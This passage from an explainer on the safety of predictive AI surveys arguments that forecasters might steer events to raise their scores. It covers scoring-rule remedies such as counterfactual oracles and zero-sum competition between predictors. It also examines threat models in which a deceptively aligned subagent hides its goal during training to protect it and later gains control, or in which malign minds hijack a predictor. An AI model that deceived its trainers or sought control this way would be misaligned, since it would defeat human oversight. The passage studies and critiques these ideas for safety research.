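John_Maxwell and Hubinger also discussed whether a predictor would recognise its own forecasts as a cause of events. John_Maxwell argued that it would have no special awareness of itself. Its data are usually about other things, so it would have to learn about itself by observation, much as a neuroscientist learns about brains. Hubinger replied that training favours simple models, and that if the data did force a predictor to model itself, the simplest solution would be to use the same machinery to make forecasts and to represent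 itself. They didn't settle the matter, but a predictor that can't connect its forecasts with their effects can't deliberately exploit those effects.

### How a system could come to maximise the score anyway

Some training methods do take the forecast's influence into account. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method. If the newspaper's system announced 90% on some days and 100% on others, its average scores would be 0.820 and 0.892 respectively, and the method would move it towards 100%. A system that kept a table of the average score for each announcement would also end up announcing 100%.

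Selection between models can reward steering even if each model learns only from recorded outcomes. Suppose a chain of newspapers runs ten forecasters in ten similar cities and keeps the one with the best record after a year. A forecaster that always predicts a bank run tends to win, because its forecasts lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes its city the most predictable. Nobody at the company has to want a run, or even know that the forecasts influence depositors. Treutlein and Hudson give a more technical version, in which developers search for the learning algorithm with the lowest total loss while its predictions affect the data.

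Hudson lists two further routes that don't need feedback during training. In one, the network contains a search process that chooses predictions by their expected score. In the other, the system generalises badly from historical data to a setting where it has influence. On historical data, "report what you believe" and "report whatever will score best" give identical outputs, because forecasts can't change past events. They differ only once people act on the forecasts, so we can't tell from a perfect record on old data which one the system has learned.

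The strength of the steering argument therefore depends on the system. It is strong for a forecaster that developers select or reinforce for accuracy on outcomes it has influenced. Repeated retraining on such outcomes is less concerning, because it leads towards fixed points without favouring the high-scoring ones. For a model trained once on old text, the argument depends on the further assumption that training produced a system that aims at its score. Low loss on the old text doesn't require such an aim, because a model can do equally well by reporting what it believes, without calculating the effects of its report.

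### Forecasts that nobody reads

The simplest remedy is to score the system only on outcomes it could not have influenced. In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed such a design, called the counterfactual oracle. Before anyone reads an answer, a random device decides whether to seal it. The operators use the unsealed answers but never score them. They leave the sealed answers unread until after the event, then score them against what happened.

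Suppose the newspaper seals one forecast in twenty. A sealed forecast of a bank run can't frighten anyone, so its contents don't affect the chance of a run. The system doesn't know which forecasts will be sealed, and its best policy is to report how likely a run would be if readers never saw the forecast.

This is the right question for some purposes. A health ministry may want to know how bad an epidemic would become if it did nothing in response to the forecast. But once people read the answer, it no longer describes what will happen. In the example, if the chance of a bank run is 70% without a forecast, publishing that figure raises the chance to 71.8%, and publishing it again the next week could raise it further.

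The method also produces little training data, since nineteen out of twenty forecasts never receive a score. Sealing does the most harm when the forecasts matter most, because a sealed warning can't help anyone. Sealing also only blocks influence through the answer itself. A system that cared about its scores on later questions could still use an unsealed answer to make those questions easier. One that could tamper with its computer or with the recording of outcomes could raise its score that way. The method therefore removes one incentive to steer events, but relies on the system to care only about the current question and to act only through its answers.

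### Separate forecasts for each decision

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified Covid-19 example. Policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. There are few infections if they introduce it and many if they don't. No single forecast can be right, because one above 50% prevents the infections and any other allows them.

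The problem disappears if the forecaster gives two numbers, one for each policy. It can report a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both numbers are correct whichever policy the policymakers choose. Climate scientists already make forecasts like this when they estimate future temperatures under various levels of pollution.

Boeken and colleagues prove exactly when the structure of causes and effects guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists. The condition must capture every path by which the forecast could influence the outcome, and it must leave no hidden common cause that links them. These requirements are plausibly met if the forecast matters only because a committee reads it and chooses between two policies. They are much harder to meet for a bank run, where the forecast affects the outcome through the separate decisions of thousands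 of depositors. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the predictor can still influence what he orders.

Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to lie. Hudson explains it with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker who wants a project to succeed must choose between plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 25% chance. If the predictor reports honestly, the decision-maker chooses A, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the predictor claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses B, and the lie goes undetected because A is never tried. The predictor's honest forecast for B then has a higher expected score, −0.56, because B's failure is fairly predictable.

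In the intensive care example, the predictor would correctly report a 90% risk of death without extra care but falsely report an even higher risk with it. The unit would then withhold the care. This would benefit the predictor because the quadratic score gives it 0.82 for a patient with a 90% risk of death and only 0.68 for one with a 20% risk.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in such cases, even when a correct conditional forecast exists. They offer two solutions. The first adds a strictly proper score to a reward based on how much the decision-maker values the outcome. If the reward for the project's success is large enough, the predictor no longer gains by steering the decision-maker towards failure. But the decision-maker must state how much they value every outcome, and the predictor no longer fits the definition of a prediction-only system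 because it is now rewarded for the effects of its outputs.

The second solution rewards only the match between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes that it produces. This keeps the (p − q)² term of the Brier penalty and drops q(1 − q). But q is unknown, and a single yes-or-no outcome isn't enough to replace it. If two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, follow the same forecast, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average and can be used instead. A hospital may have many similar patients, but a newspaper usually has only one bank of a given kind to forecast, and the bank's depositors don't provide independent outcomes because they react to the same news.

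In the bank run example, this score would remove any reason to announce that a run is certain. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would also score equally well, so the score wouldn't protect the bank from an accurate forecast of collapse.

### Competition between predictors

Hudson's own solution is to use at least two predictors and reward each for doing better than the others. With two predictors, each receives its own score minus the other's. If one steers the decision-maker towards an easily predictable outcome, the other can predict that outcome just as easily, so the advantage cancels out. Each can gain only by predicting whatever happens more accurately than the other.

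The decision-maker also needs a rule for when predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each plan and chooses the plan with the best of these. Suppose one predictor gives plan A a 20% chance of success, while its rival gives an honest forecast of 50%. The decision-maker uses the 50% figure and still chooses A. The first predictor's expected score is then 0.22 below its rival's, whereas an honest forecast would have made the difference zero. A predictor that overrates a bad plan also risks a lower score, because its rival can forecast that plan honestly and beat it if the decision-maker tries the plan.

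Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the decision-maker chooses the plan he would have chosen if he had known the truth. The decision-maker doesn't have to put a number on how much he values each outcome. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only rules with this zero-sum form can achieve this result, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentive by accident. The method can handle long lists of options. The decision-maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half contains the best plan, so a thousand plans would take about ten comparisons.

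The main theorem assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Real predictors have different information and make different mistakes, so choosing the most favourable forecast would tend to select plans that one of them happened to overrate. Hudson's alternative for two predictors averages their forecasts, but it works only if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition.

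Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker was more likely to choose actions for which the models predicted better outcomes. Without any intervention, the models became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, partly because they influenced it to choose predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With models trained on the zero-sum score, both kept improving.

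In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Removing the incentive, by having training ignore how forecasts affected decisions, reduced the steering. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model's forecast reduced it faster and further. Hudson speculates that this worked because the more accurate version would gain from getting the neglected action chosen, which would expose the other version's mistake.

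The models in these experiments learned to steer because Hudson's training program calculated how each forecast would affect the decision and rewarded the model accordingly. Ordinary training doesn't include that calculation. The results are therefore evidence that competition can remove steering in a simple setting, but they don't show how often a predictor trained in the usual way would learn to steer.

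## The view that a goal-seeking program could form inside the predictor

A model trained once on old text can't lower its training loss by influencing events. It could still be dangerous if training happened to produce an inner optimiser, meaning a program inside the model that pursues a goal of its own. This could happen without anyone intending it, and a low prediction loss wouldn't reveal it.

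Researchers have given four main arguments that a goal-seeking program could form inside a predictor, mostly in essays and forum posts that leave some steps implicit. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) wrote the arguments out as numbered premises, filled in missing steps and tried to refute each argument. The paper is about imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict what a person would do next. Training a base model on human writing is one example. Cohen and Hutter call the hypothetical goal-seeking program a "subagent".

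### Deciding what to think about

The oldest argument comes from *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Replying to people who thought otherwise, he argued that an AI that only answered questions would need goals to decide how to think. It would have to choose what information to gather, which methods to try and which of countless possible responses to give. Even answering "7:30" when a friend asks the time depends on purposeful actions, such as buying a watch, learning to read it and looking at it.

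Yudkowsky also argued that a process powerful enough to find superhuman answers could have effects that nobody intended. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for how well they reproduced, yet it produced people with drives of their own, who have since changed much of Earth's land surface.

The essay is about oracles that can improve their own code. The version that Cohen and Hutter reconstruct is about prediction:

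1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires choices about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those choices must serve a goal, which is to make an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve after gaining complete control over humanity and directing all available resources towards the goal.
5. The subagent that directs attention will recognise this and try to gain control.

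Suppose a network is predicting the next line of a mathematician's proof. It can do only a limited amount of arithmetic per word, so part of it might choose whether to use that arithmetic for algebra or for recalling similar proofs. Cohen and Hutter are willing to call this part a goal-directed agent. But they object that "most goals" in premise 4 is too loose, because taking control mainly helps with long-term goals, and the network must predict the next line almost immediately.

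Their main objection is to premise 5. To choose between algebra and recall, the subagent needs a model of what its choices affect. In a narrow model, they affect only the current computation, and nothing matters after the prediction comes out. In a wide model, they are events in a physical computer on Earth and might have effects outside the machine. Both models fit everything the subagent has experienced, because none of its choices has ever visibly affected the outside world before the computation finished. The narrow model is much simpler, so a subagent that favours simple explanations would adopt it. It would have no reason to consider taking over a data centre, because in that model its choices could not lead to that.

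A good predictor of people has to know a lot about Earth, including its computers, so its picture of Earth may already contain the machine it runs on. Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model would still require something extra, because this picture contains only what the subagent actually does, whereas choosing requires working out what would happen if it did something else. The subagent would have to single out one computer in its picture of Earth and replace that computer's state with each option in turn. They add that the physics of a modelled world doesn't determine how to feed choices into the model or read observations out of it. Those rules have to be added, and the wide model needs complicated ones. The subagent could therefore know a great deal about data centres without treating its own choices as events in one.

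An unusual computation might affect the outside world by making the hardware behave in ways its designers ruled out. But the subagent would first have to come across such an effect. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because engineers work hard to prevent these effects in normal use, and a subagent with the narrow model has no reason to look for them.

The disagreement is about premise 5, specifically which model the subagent would learn. The reply works well for training on recorded text, where the right answer exists before the computation starts, but less well for a forecaster that learns from outcomes its forecasts have influenced. The accuracy of a published forecast of a bank run depends on what depositors do after reading it, so a model that covers only events up to publication would give wrong estimates of how accurate each possible forecast will be. A subagent in that system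 would have a reason to learn how its outputs affect people.

### Predicting people who plan

Yudkowsky made a shorter argument in a 2023 social media post. If a system can simulate a person doing mathematics or means-end reasoning, he wrote, the ability to do those things must exist somewhere inside it. Means-end reasoning is working out which actions would lead to a goal. The post doesn't spell out why this would be dangerous, so Cohen and Hutter supply a second premise:

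1. If an imitator can simulate people doing means-end reasoning, it contains a routine that can do means-end reasoning.
2. That routine will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over people, and so it will do that.

Critics think the argument confuses two kinds of planning. People plan reasonably well but stop when a plan seems good enough, while an ideal planner would use every resource it could ever reach. To predict what people write and do, a network needs to reproduce human planning, and simulating an ideal planner would make its predictions worse.

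Their other reply is that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions, and a description of what those actions do. Suppose the network is predicting the emails of a manager who wants to manufacture computers. The routine might receive "manufacture computers" as the goal and keystrokes as the actions, along with the information that keystrokes can send emails and move money from a bank account. It returns a sequence of keystrokes, which physically is just a set of values in a computer's memory. No one has sent an email or paid a supplier, and the network uses the result only to estimate what the manager will type next.

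Computing the plan would also carry it out in one case, where the available actions are writes to the network's own memory and returning the plan performs those writes. But the routine is supposed to exist because the network has to imitate human planners, and human planners don't choose among values in the network's memory. Predicting the manager doesn't require giving the routine those actions as inputs.

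The disagreement is about premise 2, the step from working out a plan to acting on it. Cohen and Hutter have the stronger argument as long as the claim is that the planning routine would escape by itself. But if a company connects the network's text output to a real email account, the company has supplied the missing step, and the manager's plan may well go ahead, though the goal would still be the manager's.

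Both replies are compatible with premise 1. A network that predicts planners well probably contains machinery for planning, which matters for the next argument because training might reuse that machinery for something else.

### Accurate predictions as a disguise

Deceptive alignment is the hypothesised case in which an inner optimiser performs well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. The idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2019 paper that also gave the strict definition of a goal as an internal search. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper argues only that deceptive alignment could happen, and supports this with examples of reinforcement learning agents. Hubinger, the paper's lead author, has said that the conclusion applies to any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter consider this poorly supported,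 because computer scientists don't usually accept claims about one algorithm based on examples from another.

The forum post *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes how the same thing might happen with prediction. Some final goals may have very simple descriptions, and predicting well may help achieve them. A network that fits its data in the simplest way it can find might end up with one of these goals. It would predict well as long as it expected bad predictions to have bad consequences for its goal, and might stop once it expected no further changes to its weights.

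Adapted from the reconstruction by Cohen and Hutter, the full argument is:

1. Training looks for a network that gives high probability to what people actually did.
2. One such network simulates how a person might behave in the given context and outputs the resulting probabilities.
3. Another such network contains a subagent with a goal of its own. The subagent believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs in training affect how its weights change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
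4. The subagent predicts accurately in training, so that training leaves its goal intact.
5. After training, it uses its outputs to gain control and pursue the goal.
6. Both networks do equally well in training, so training might produce the one with the subagent.

The first reply concerns the beliefs in premise 3. A subagent could have formed only because it helped the network predict, so training would have given it only the beliefs that were useful for predicting. To predict, it can treat the computation as its whole environment, in which information comes in from a complicated outside world, the network makes a prediction, and nothing needs to exist afterwards. The subagent has never observed the network affecting the world. Cohen and Hutter think the conditions of human survival lead people to assume that any intelligent agent would believe in a lasting world that contains it.

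They make a similar point about the subagent's belief that it is a particular program. Facts about physics don't determine what an agent should count as itself, and existing planning algorithms appear to work without an answer to that question, because they only need a way to predict what follows from each available action. A subagent with beliefs about its identity and its future therefore takes more to specify than the argument suggests, which makes it a less natural product of training.

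The second reply, which concerns premise 4, is that the subagent couldn't protect itself even if it wanted to. Since the network predicts people well, some part of it must work out what a person would do. In training, the subagent only has to let this part run and pass on its answer. "A rock could do that," Cohen and Hutter write. A fixed connection would do the job equally well, and the subagent's weights would be more useful for something else, such as spotting unusual cases where the usual answer is wrong. The gradient will therefore tend to change those weights.

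The subagent also can't choose outputs that prevent this. In training, it can essentially only approve the answer or not. If it doesn't approve, the prediction gets worse and the next update weakens whatever caused that. If it does, the gradient still has a separate value for each of a very large number of weights, and the subagent can't bring all those values close to zero with a single yes-or-no choice.

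An invented example shows how this pressure would work and where it might run out. Suppose the imitating part of the network gives the recorded word a probability of 90%, and the subagent controls a gate that mixes this answer with a worse one that gives the word 10%. With the gate half open, the word gets 50%, and the gradient strongly favours opening it further. With the gate 99.99% open, the word gets almost exactly 90%. If the gate is a standard logistic function, the gradient on it is now about 4,500 times smaller, and so is the gradient on every weight that affects the output only through the gate. Training quickly pushes the subagent towards always keeping the gate open, but the pressure weakens as it gets closer. Weights that encode plans for later could then survive for some time, unless training repurposes them. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step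 unless the gradient maintains it, which would slowly erase plans that didn't improve the predictions.

The case is harder if the subagent and the imitating part share weights. The subagent might plan with the same machinery that predicts human planners. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns both to recognise the subject of a picture and to name the artist in a sound recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings but continue with pictures, it will gradually lose its ability to name artists, because training keeps adjusting the shared weights for pictures. Cohen and Hutter expect an unused ability to deceive to decay in the same way.

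They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument". It depends on how engineers design the network, and they are more confident in arguments that don't depend on design, since nobody knows what future AI systems will look like. Someone who believes in deceptive alignment could accept the picture-and-sound comparison and still ask how long the decay takes compared with the length of training. Answering that would require experiments on trained networks.

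The disputed premises are that a subagent would come to believe it has a future worth protecting (premise 3) and that it could protect that future (premise 4). The argument needs both. For a predictor trained on recorded data, premise 3 seems weaker, because nothing in the training depends on what happens after an output. Premise 4 might hold for a while if the subagent's plans took up few weights and the gradient on those weights was tiny.

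### What deceptive alignment would require

Sceptics of deceptive alignment have broken it down into four properties that one network would need to have at the same time:

1. It has a goal about the outside world.
2. The goal extends over a long time, well beyond the current training example.
3. It understands what the training objective is, so it can perform well on purpose.
4. It has situational awareness, including the knowledge that its outputs in training affect how its weights will change.

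Learning to predict text may well produce the third property in some form, but it gives little support to a long-term goal. In pre-training, the context always comes from recorded text and the loss for each word is calculated separately, so the network can never gain by predicting badly now in order to predict better later.

The goal would also have to extend far into the future for deception to be worthwhile. Pre-training can involve trillions of words, and developers usually follow it with further training in which they watch the model closely. A subagent would have to care more about what it could achieve after all this training than about everything it could achieve before then. Caring about the next ten words instead of only the next one wouldn't be enough to make deception worthwhile. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so it can't jump to a horizon of years, even if that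 horizon would eventually be useful.

Deception requires both a goal that extends far ahead and situational awareness, and each property helps with deception only if the network already has the other. The gradient therefore may not lead to a deceptive subagent, even though one would predict better in training than a subagent that openly pursues its own goal. As a simple model, suppose the improvement is h × s, where h is how far ahead the goal extends and s is the degree of situational awareness. The rate of improvement from increasing h is s, and the rate from increasing s is h. If a network starts with neither property, both rates are zero, so the gradient doesn't push it towards either.

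The sceptical argument shows that a model wouldn't develop knowledge about itself or a long-term goal for the sake of deception, but it doesn't rule out that one of them develops for another reason. It assumes that knowledge about language models doesn't help to predict text from the internet, which is less true now that so much of this text discusses language models or was written by them. A model that predicts such text well will know how developers train networks. It would still have to apply this knowledge to itself, but that is a smaller step than acquiring it from nothing. It is much harder to see how a goal that extends over years would help with ordinary prediction. Developers may give the model such a goal if they later train it on long tasks, but it would then no longer be a system trained only to predict.

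The order in which the properties appear also matters. Suppose the epidemic forecaster comes to aim at predicting infections, while training scores it on recorded infections, and it doesn't distinguish the two. It can't be pretending, because it knows of only one target. When people stop testing and its forecasts come out too high, the gradient corrects the aim along with the forecast. Pretence requires both a goal and a separate idea of what training rewards. If the network understands the training objective before it has any goal, training can turn that understanding into the goal, and nothing pushes a rival goal to form. A language model starts learning what its data look like from the first step, so the dangerous order, in which a lasting goal comes first, seems unlikely.

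### Prediction as an easy goal to instil

Hubinger himself thinks that prediction is less prone to this problem than other training objectives. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues describe predictive models as the easiest inner alignment problem they know of. Inner alignment means getting a trained network to aim at the objective that its developers trained it on. They think this is easier for predictive models because prediction is a simple objective.

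A network trained to predict should need little extra to aim at prediction, because it only has to represent what the data will show next, and it needs a model of the world and of how events end up in the data anyway. Aiming to do what people want, as an assistant is supposed to, is harder. The network would have to represent human wishes, including many exceptions that people rarely state, and there are many similar but wrong targets, such as what people will approve of.

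"Prediction" can loosely describe several different aims. Hubinger and colleagues list things a language model might contain, including an agent that minimises its loss, an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run, and an agent that pursues a stand-in goal such as producing grammatical sentences. The agent that maximises long-run accuracy could have a reason to make the world more predictable, even though its goal sounds almost identical to the training objective. When discussing how to use predictive models, Hubinger and colleagues assume a "myopic" one, which makes each output the best prediction it can and never sacrifices one prediction to make later ones easier. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would do this.

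They don't claim that low loss guarantees a myopic predictor. They say people can't safely do anything with a model if they know only that it learned from a prediction task, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

Both sides of the argument about deceptive alignment therefore appeal to simplicity. *Notes on Learning the Prior* raises the possibility that the simplest fit to the data is an agent with a simple final goal that predicts well as a means to it. But such an agent also needs a reason to predict well, which requires beliefs about training, itself and what it could do later. A network that predicts directly needs none of these. This favours the direct predictor, provided that what counts as simple in gradient descent is roughly what a person would call simple. Cohen and Hutter, and Hubinger and colleagues, both rely on something like this assumption, and nobody can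 yet check it by calculating how easily training would reach each kind of network.

### Scheming minds among the hypotheses

The fourth argument doesn't depend on gradient descent. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an ideal predictor that favours simple explanations, and argued that intelligent beings inside some of those explanations might take control of its predictions.

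The ideal predictor uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that might have produced its data and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data so far and predicts with a weighted average of the rest. No real computer could run this method, because it involves infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

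*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, another forum post, gives an example of how people might use such a predictor. A person will go into a sealed room, think about a question for a year, and write down an answer. Others ask the predictor what the answer will be so they can act on it a year early. Anything that could corrupt that one prediction could influence what they do next.

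Christiano's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good predictor takes many possible explanations of its data seriously and gives more weight to simpler ones.
2. A short program can describe a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings eventually evolve.
3. Some of these beings might realise that predictors in other universes consider programs like the one that describes theirs, and might want to influence those universes.
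4. They could arrange for their universe to output a copy of the data that some important predictor is trying to explain.
5. Their program would then fit all the data so far, and the predictor would give it substantial weight.
6. At a decisive moment they would output a false continuation that serves their interests, and people would act on it.

Past accuracy gives no protection, because the beings would match the data perfectly until the prediction they cared about. A false prediction would expose them once people could check it, but by then it might already have had the effect they wanted.

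Premise 2 is fairly plausible. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that the program has to specify the laws of a universe and an output channel, which is a rule for reading data out of that universe. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the channel might be the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. Neither the laws nor the channel has to describe the beings, who arise by themselves if the laws allow it.

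The dispute depends on premise 5, because an explanation needs a short total description to get substantial weight. The true explanation of data from a camera is also long, since it has to describe the laws of physics and then specify where in the universe the camera is, and specifying the location takes many bits. Christiano thought this left room for a shorter explanation. Cohen and Hutter consider this a mistake, because beings who want to copy the data from that camera have to pick it out from all the others, so their explanation needs just as many bits to locate it.

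Cohen had raised these objections in a 2021 forum post, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano replied in the comments that the beings would study simulated universes, look for predictors whose predictions mattered, and copy those predictors' data. They would need bits only to choose among the predictions they wanted to influence. If there were a million of these, picking the right one would take about 20 bits, far fewer than it takes to direct a simple program to one particular hard drive.

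But if that is the source of the saving, a hypothesis without any beings can have it too. "The data come from some important place where a false prediction would be valuable" narrows down the possibilities just as much. Cohen and Hutter argue that the scheming-minds hypothesis takes more bits because it adds steps to this same description. It first has to produce beings and then make them choose data in this way.

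In the 2021 discussion, Cohen guessed how many. Both hypotheses must also specify which important place the data come from, but this takes the same amount of information for each, so it cancels out.

| What the hypothesis must specify | Scheming minds (bits) | Direct description (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 | – |
| Their universe has not yet begun its output | 18 | – |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | – |
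| They decide to copy data from important places | 15 | – |
| They insert a false prediction | 5 | – |
| The data come from an important place | – | 30 |
| Total | 96 | 30 |

On these figures, the description with the scheming minds is 66 bits longer than the direct one, so the direct one has about 70 billion billion times as much weight. The minds would have almost no influence on the predictions. But the figures are rough guesses, and Cohen gave wide ranges for them, such as 18 to 150 bits for the third row.

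The figure in the third row is so high because the beings can't see their universe's output. Cohen's original post had described the output as a tape that the program can write on but nothing inside the simulated universe can read. The beings could build a giant beacon without ever learning whether it had affected the tape. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0, so intelligence wouldn't help them any more than it helps someone guess a fair coin toss. Christiano had replied that the honest explanation faces the same uncertainty, since it also has to get its 1s and 0s the right way round. He argued that the beings would only need to influence a small share of the possible output rules and could try many at once, such as by controlling the most energetic events in their universe or arranging star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern. He thought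 a simple output rule was much more likely to pick up signals like these than the contents of an ordinary camera.

After seeing the estimates, Christiano asked whether the third row meant the number of bits needed to specify the simplest output that an advanced civilisation could control with modest resources. He also proposed a version of the hypothesis that would need fewer bits, in which a short program scans many possible universes for patterns that look like deliberate messages and outputs whatever they contain. This would replace the first three rows and, he thought, most of the fourth. Cohen lowered his estimate for the third row to 25 bits after considering it in Christiano's terms. That change alone would still leave the scheming minds 51 bits behind. He also agreed that the scanning program would save a significant number of bits, and tentatively thought it would be within 8 to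 15 bits of one that scans for important places directly.

With the gap that small, either the scheming minds or the direct description could be more likely. If scanning for messages takes 15 more bits than scanning for important places, adding the 5 bits for the false prediction makes the scheming minds about a million times less likely than the direct description. If it takes 15 fewer bits, they are about a thousand times more likely. Christiano thought it extremely likely that messages would be easier to find, because their makers would be trying to make them easy to find. Neither of them had a way to calculate the answer.

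They also disagreed about how much effort the beings would spend. Christiano suggested that a civilisation could limit its effort by acting on the plan with a probability of only 1%, which would reduce its weight by about 7 bits. Cohen objected that someone who buys shoes with a probability of 1% pays less on average but also gets shoes only 1% of the time. Christiano answered that influence doesn't fall in proportion to weight. If the beings' program has 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, it controls 99.9% of the prediction, and halving its weight leaves it with 99.8%. This is correct, but it supports his argument only if the beings already have a large advantage, which is the point in dispute.

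Cohen and Hutter add that if the scheming-minds hypothesis really were the simpler one, people ought to believe that everything they have ever seen is probably a broadcast by intelligent beings. They take this as a sign that the bit count is wrong somewhere. They also doubt that the beings would bother, since the plan would take a lot of resources, its benefits are extremely abstract, and they could never find out whether it had worked. Christiano named the beings' motives as his own main uncertainty. Others remain divided, and *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes a shift towards giving the argument some credence, with many reservations.

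A real language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, far too little to simulate a universe until civilisations appear in it. Christiano said in 2021 that he had in mind an AI system that reasons abstractly about the universal prior and bases decisions on its conclusions, not anyone running all the programs. Such a system might work out what the beings would do without simulating them, but the beings would also have to understand the system well enough to target it. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* pointed out that the argument works only if understanding a predictor well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. Another replied that such gaps are common, since some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers it possible, but not likely,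 that his argument applies to the advanced AI systems people will actually build.

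## The view that danger comes from the agents being predicted

Christiano's argument concerns hypothetical agents that a predictor might consider while explaining its data. Ordinary text raises a more familiar version of the problem, because agents wrote nearly all of it. A network that predicts text has to predict what those agents would write, and some of them lie or want power. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this remains a serious danger even if developers build a predictor with no goals of its own. Such a predictor's output can still be what a harmful agent would have written, and people may act on it.

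They compare such a predictor to a researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would write. It would be unwise to follow the resulting advice, even if the researcher is well-meaning and only as clever as other people.

### A prompt as evidence about the world

For a base model, a prompt is the beginning of a document rather than an instruction. Hubinger and colleagues treat the prompt as an observation that this text exists somewhere the data collection could reach. A good predictor has to infer what kind of world would contain the text, then predict how the text continues in that world.

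This inference also works backwards in time. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. Similarly, if a prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then the title page of a report dated a year later, a good predictor has to estimate what the researcher did in between, which is why prompting can produce work that nobody has done yet.

A model's inferences from a prompt depend on the information it already has. Suppose a prompt mentions that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, but one that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area would favour another cause, such as an earthquake.

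Users can only put observations into a prompt, not the facts behind them. They can add a byline with a person's name, but they can't make it true that a person wrote the text. Several kinds of author could have produced the same opening, so an ideal prediction is a weighted average over them:

P(next words | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(next words | author, prompt)

If the prompt makes it 80% likely that the author is a careful chemist and 20% likely that the author is a prankster, about one in five continuations will be a prank. Each generated word shifts these probabilities, so a continuation tends to settle on one author. A network could approximate this weighted average over possible authors without storing anything like a list of them.

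Hubinger and colleagues give an example from GPT-3.5, a current OpenAI model when they wrote in 2023. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, naming an alignment research organisation, it wrote an introduction to a purported full solution. The added words apparently changed what kind of document the model was continuing. But this model had received further training after pre-training, and a document presented as a solution isn't necessarily the model's best attempt at one.

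### Why better work points to an AI author

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other fields as AI improves, so that asking a predictive model for outstanding work increasingly means asking it to predict an AI.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose AI systems write 1% of the research reports in some field. Human authors reach the quality that a user wants once in 10,000 reports, and AI authors reach it once in 10. Out of a million reports, people wrote 990,000, of which 99 are good enough. AI systems wrote 10,000, of which 1,000 are good enough. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a good enough report has an AI author is:

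P(AI | quality) = (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

Asking for this quality therefore raises the probability of an AI author from 1% to about 91%, even if the prompt never mentions AI. The table shows the result for other invented figures.

| Case | Good enough reports by people, per million reports | Good enough reports by AI, per million reports | Probability of an AI author |
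|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Lower standard, which people reach once in 100 reports and AI once in 4 | 9,900 | 2,500 | 20% |
| AI writes 10% of all reports | 90 | 10,000 | 99% |
| AI writes one report in 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

An AI author would not necessarily be harmful. If one in twenty of the AI authors that reach the original standard were misaligned, the probability of a misaligned author would be about 4.5%, and a user who generated 22 reports could expect about one from such an author. The share of misaligned authors might be much higher for some subjects. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt in which a full solution to AI alignment appears a year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to find one that quickly, so the most likely explanation may be that a deceptive AI published a false solution to manipulate whoever asked the predictor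 for it.

A predictor could imitate a malign superintelligence even if its training data contain no text written by one. A good predictor assigns some probability to such systems existing, now or in the future, and a request for work that people could hardly produce raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect predictions of malign superintelligences to appear before any real ones do. A predictor that isn't superintelligent could also attempt the imitation, though less capably. They think even human-level attempts could be dangerous, especially in large numbers.

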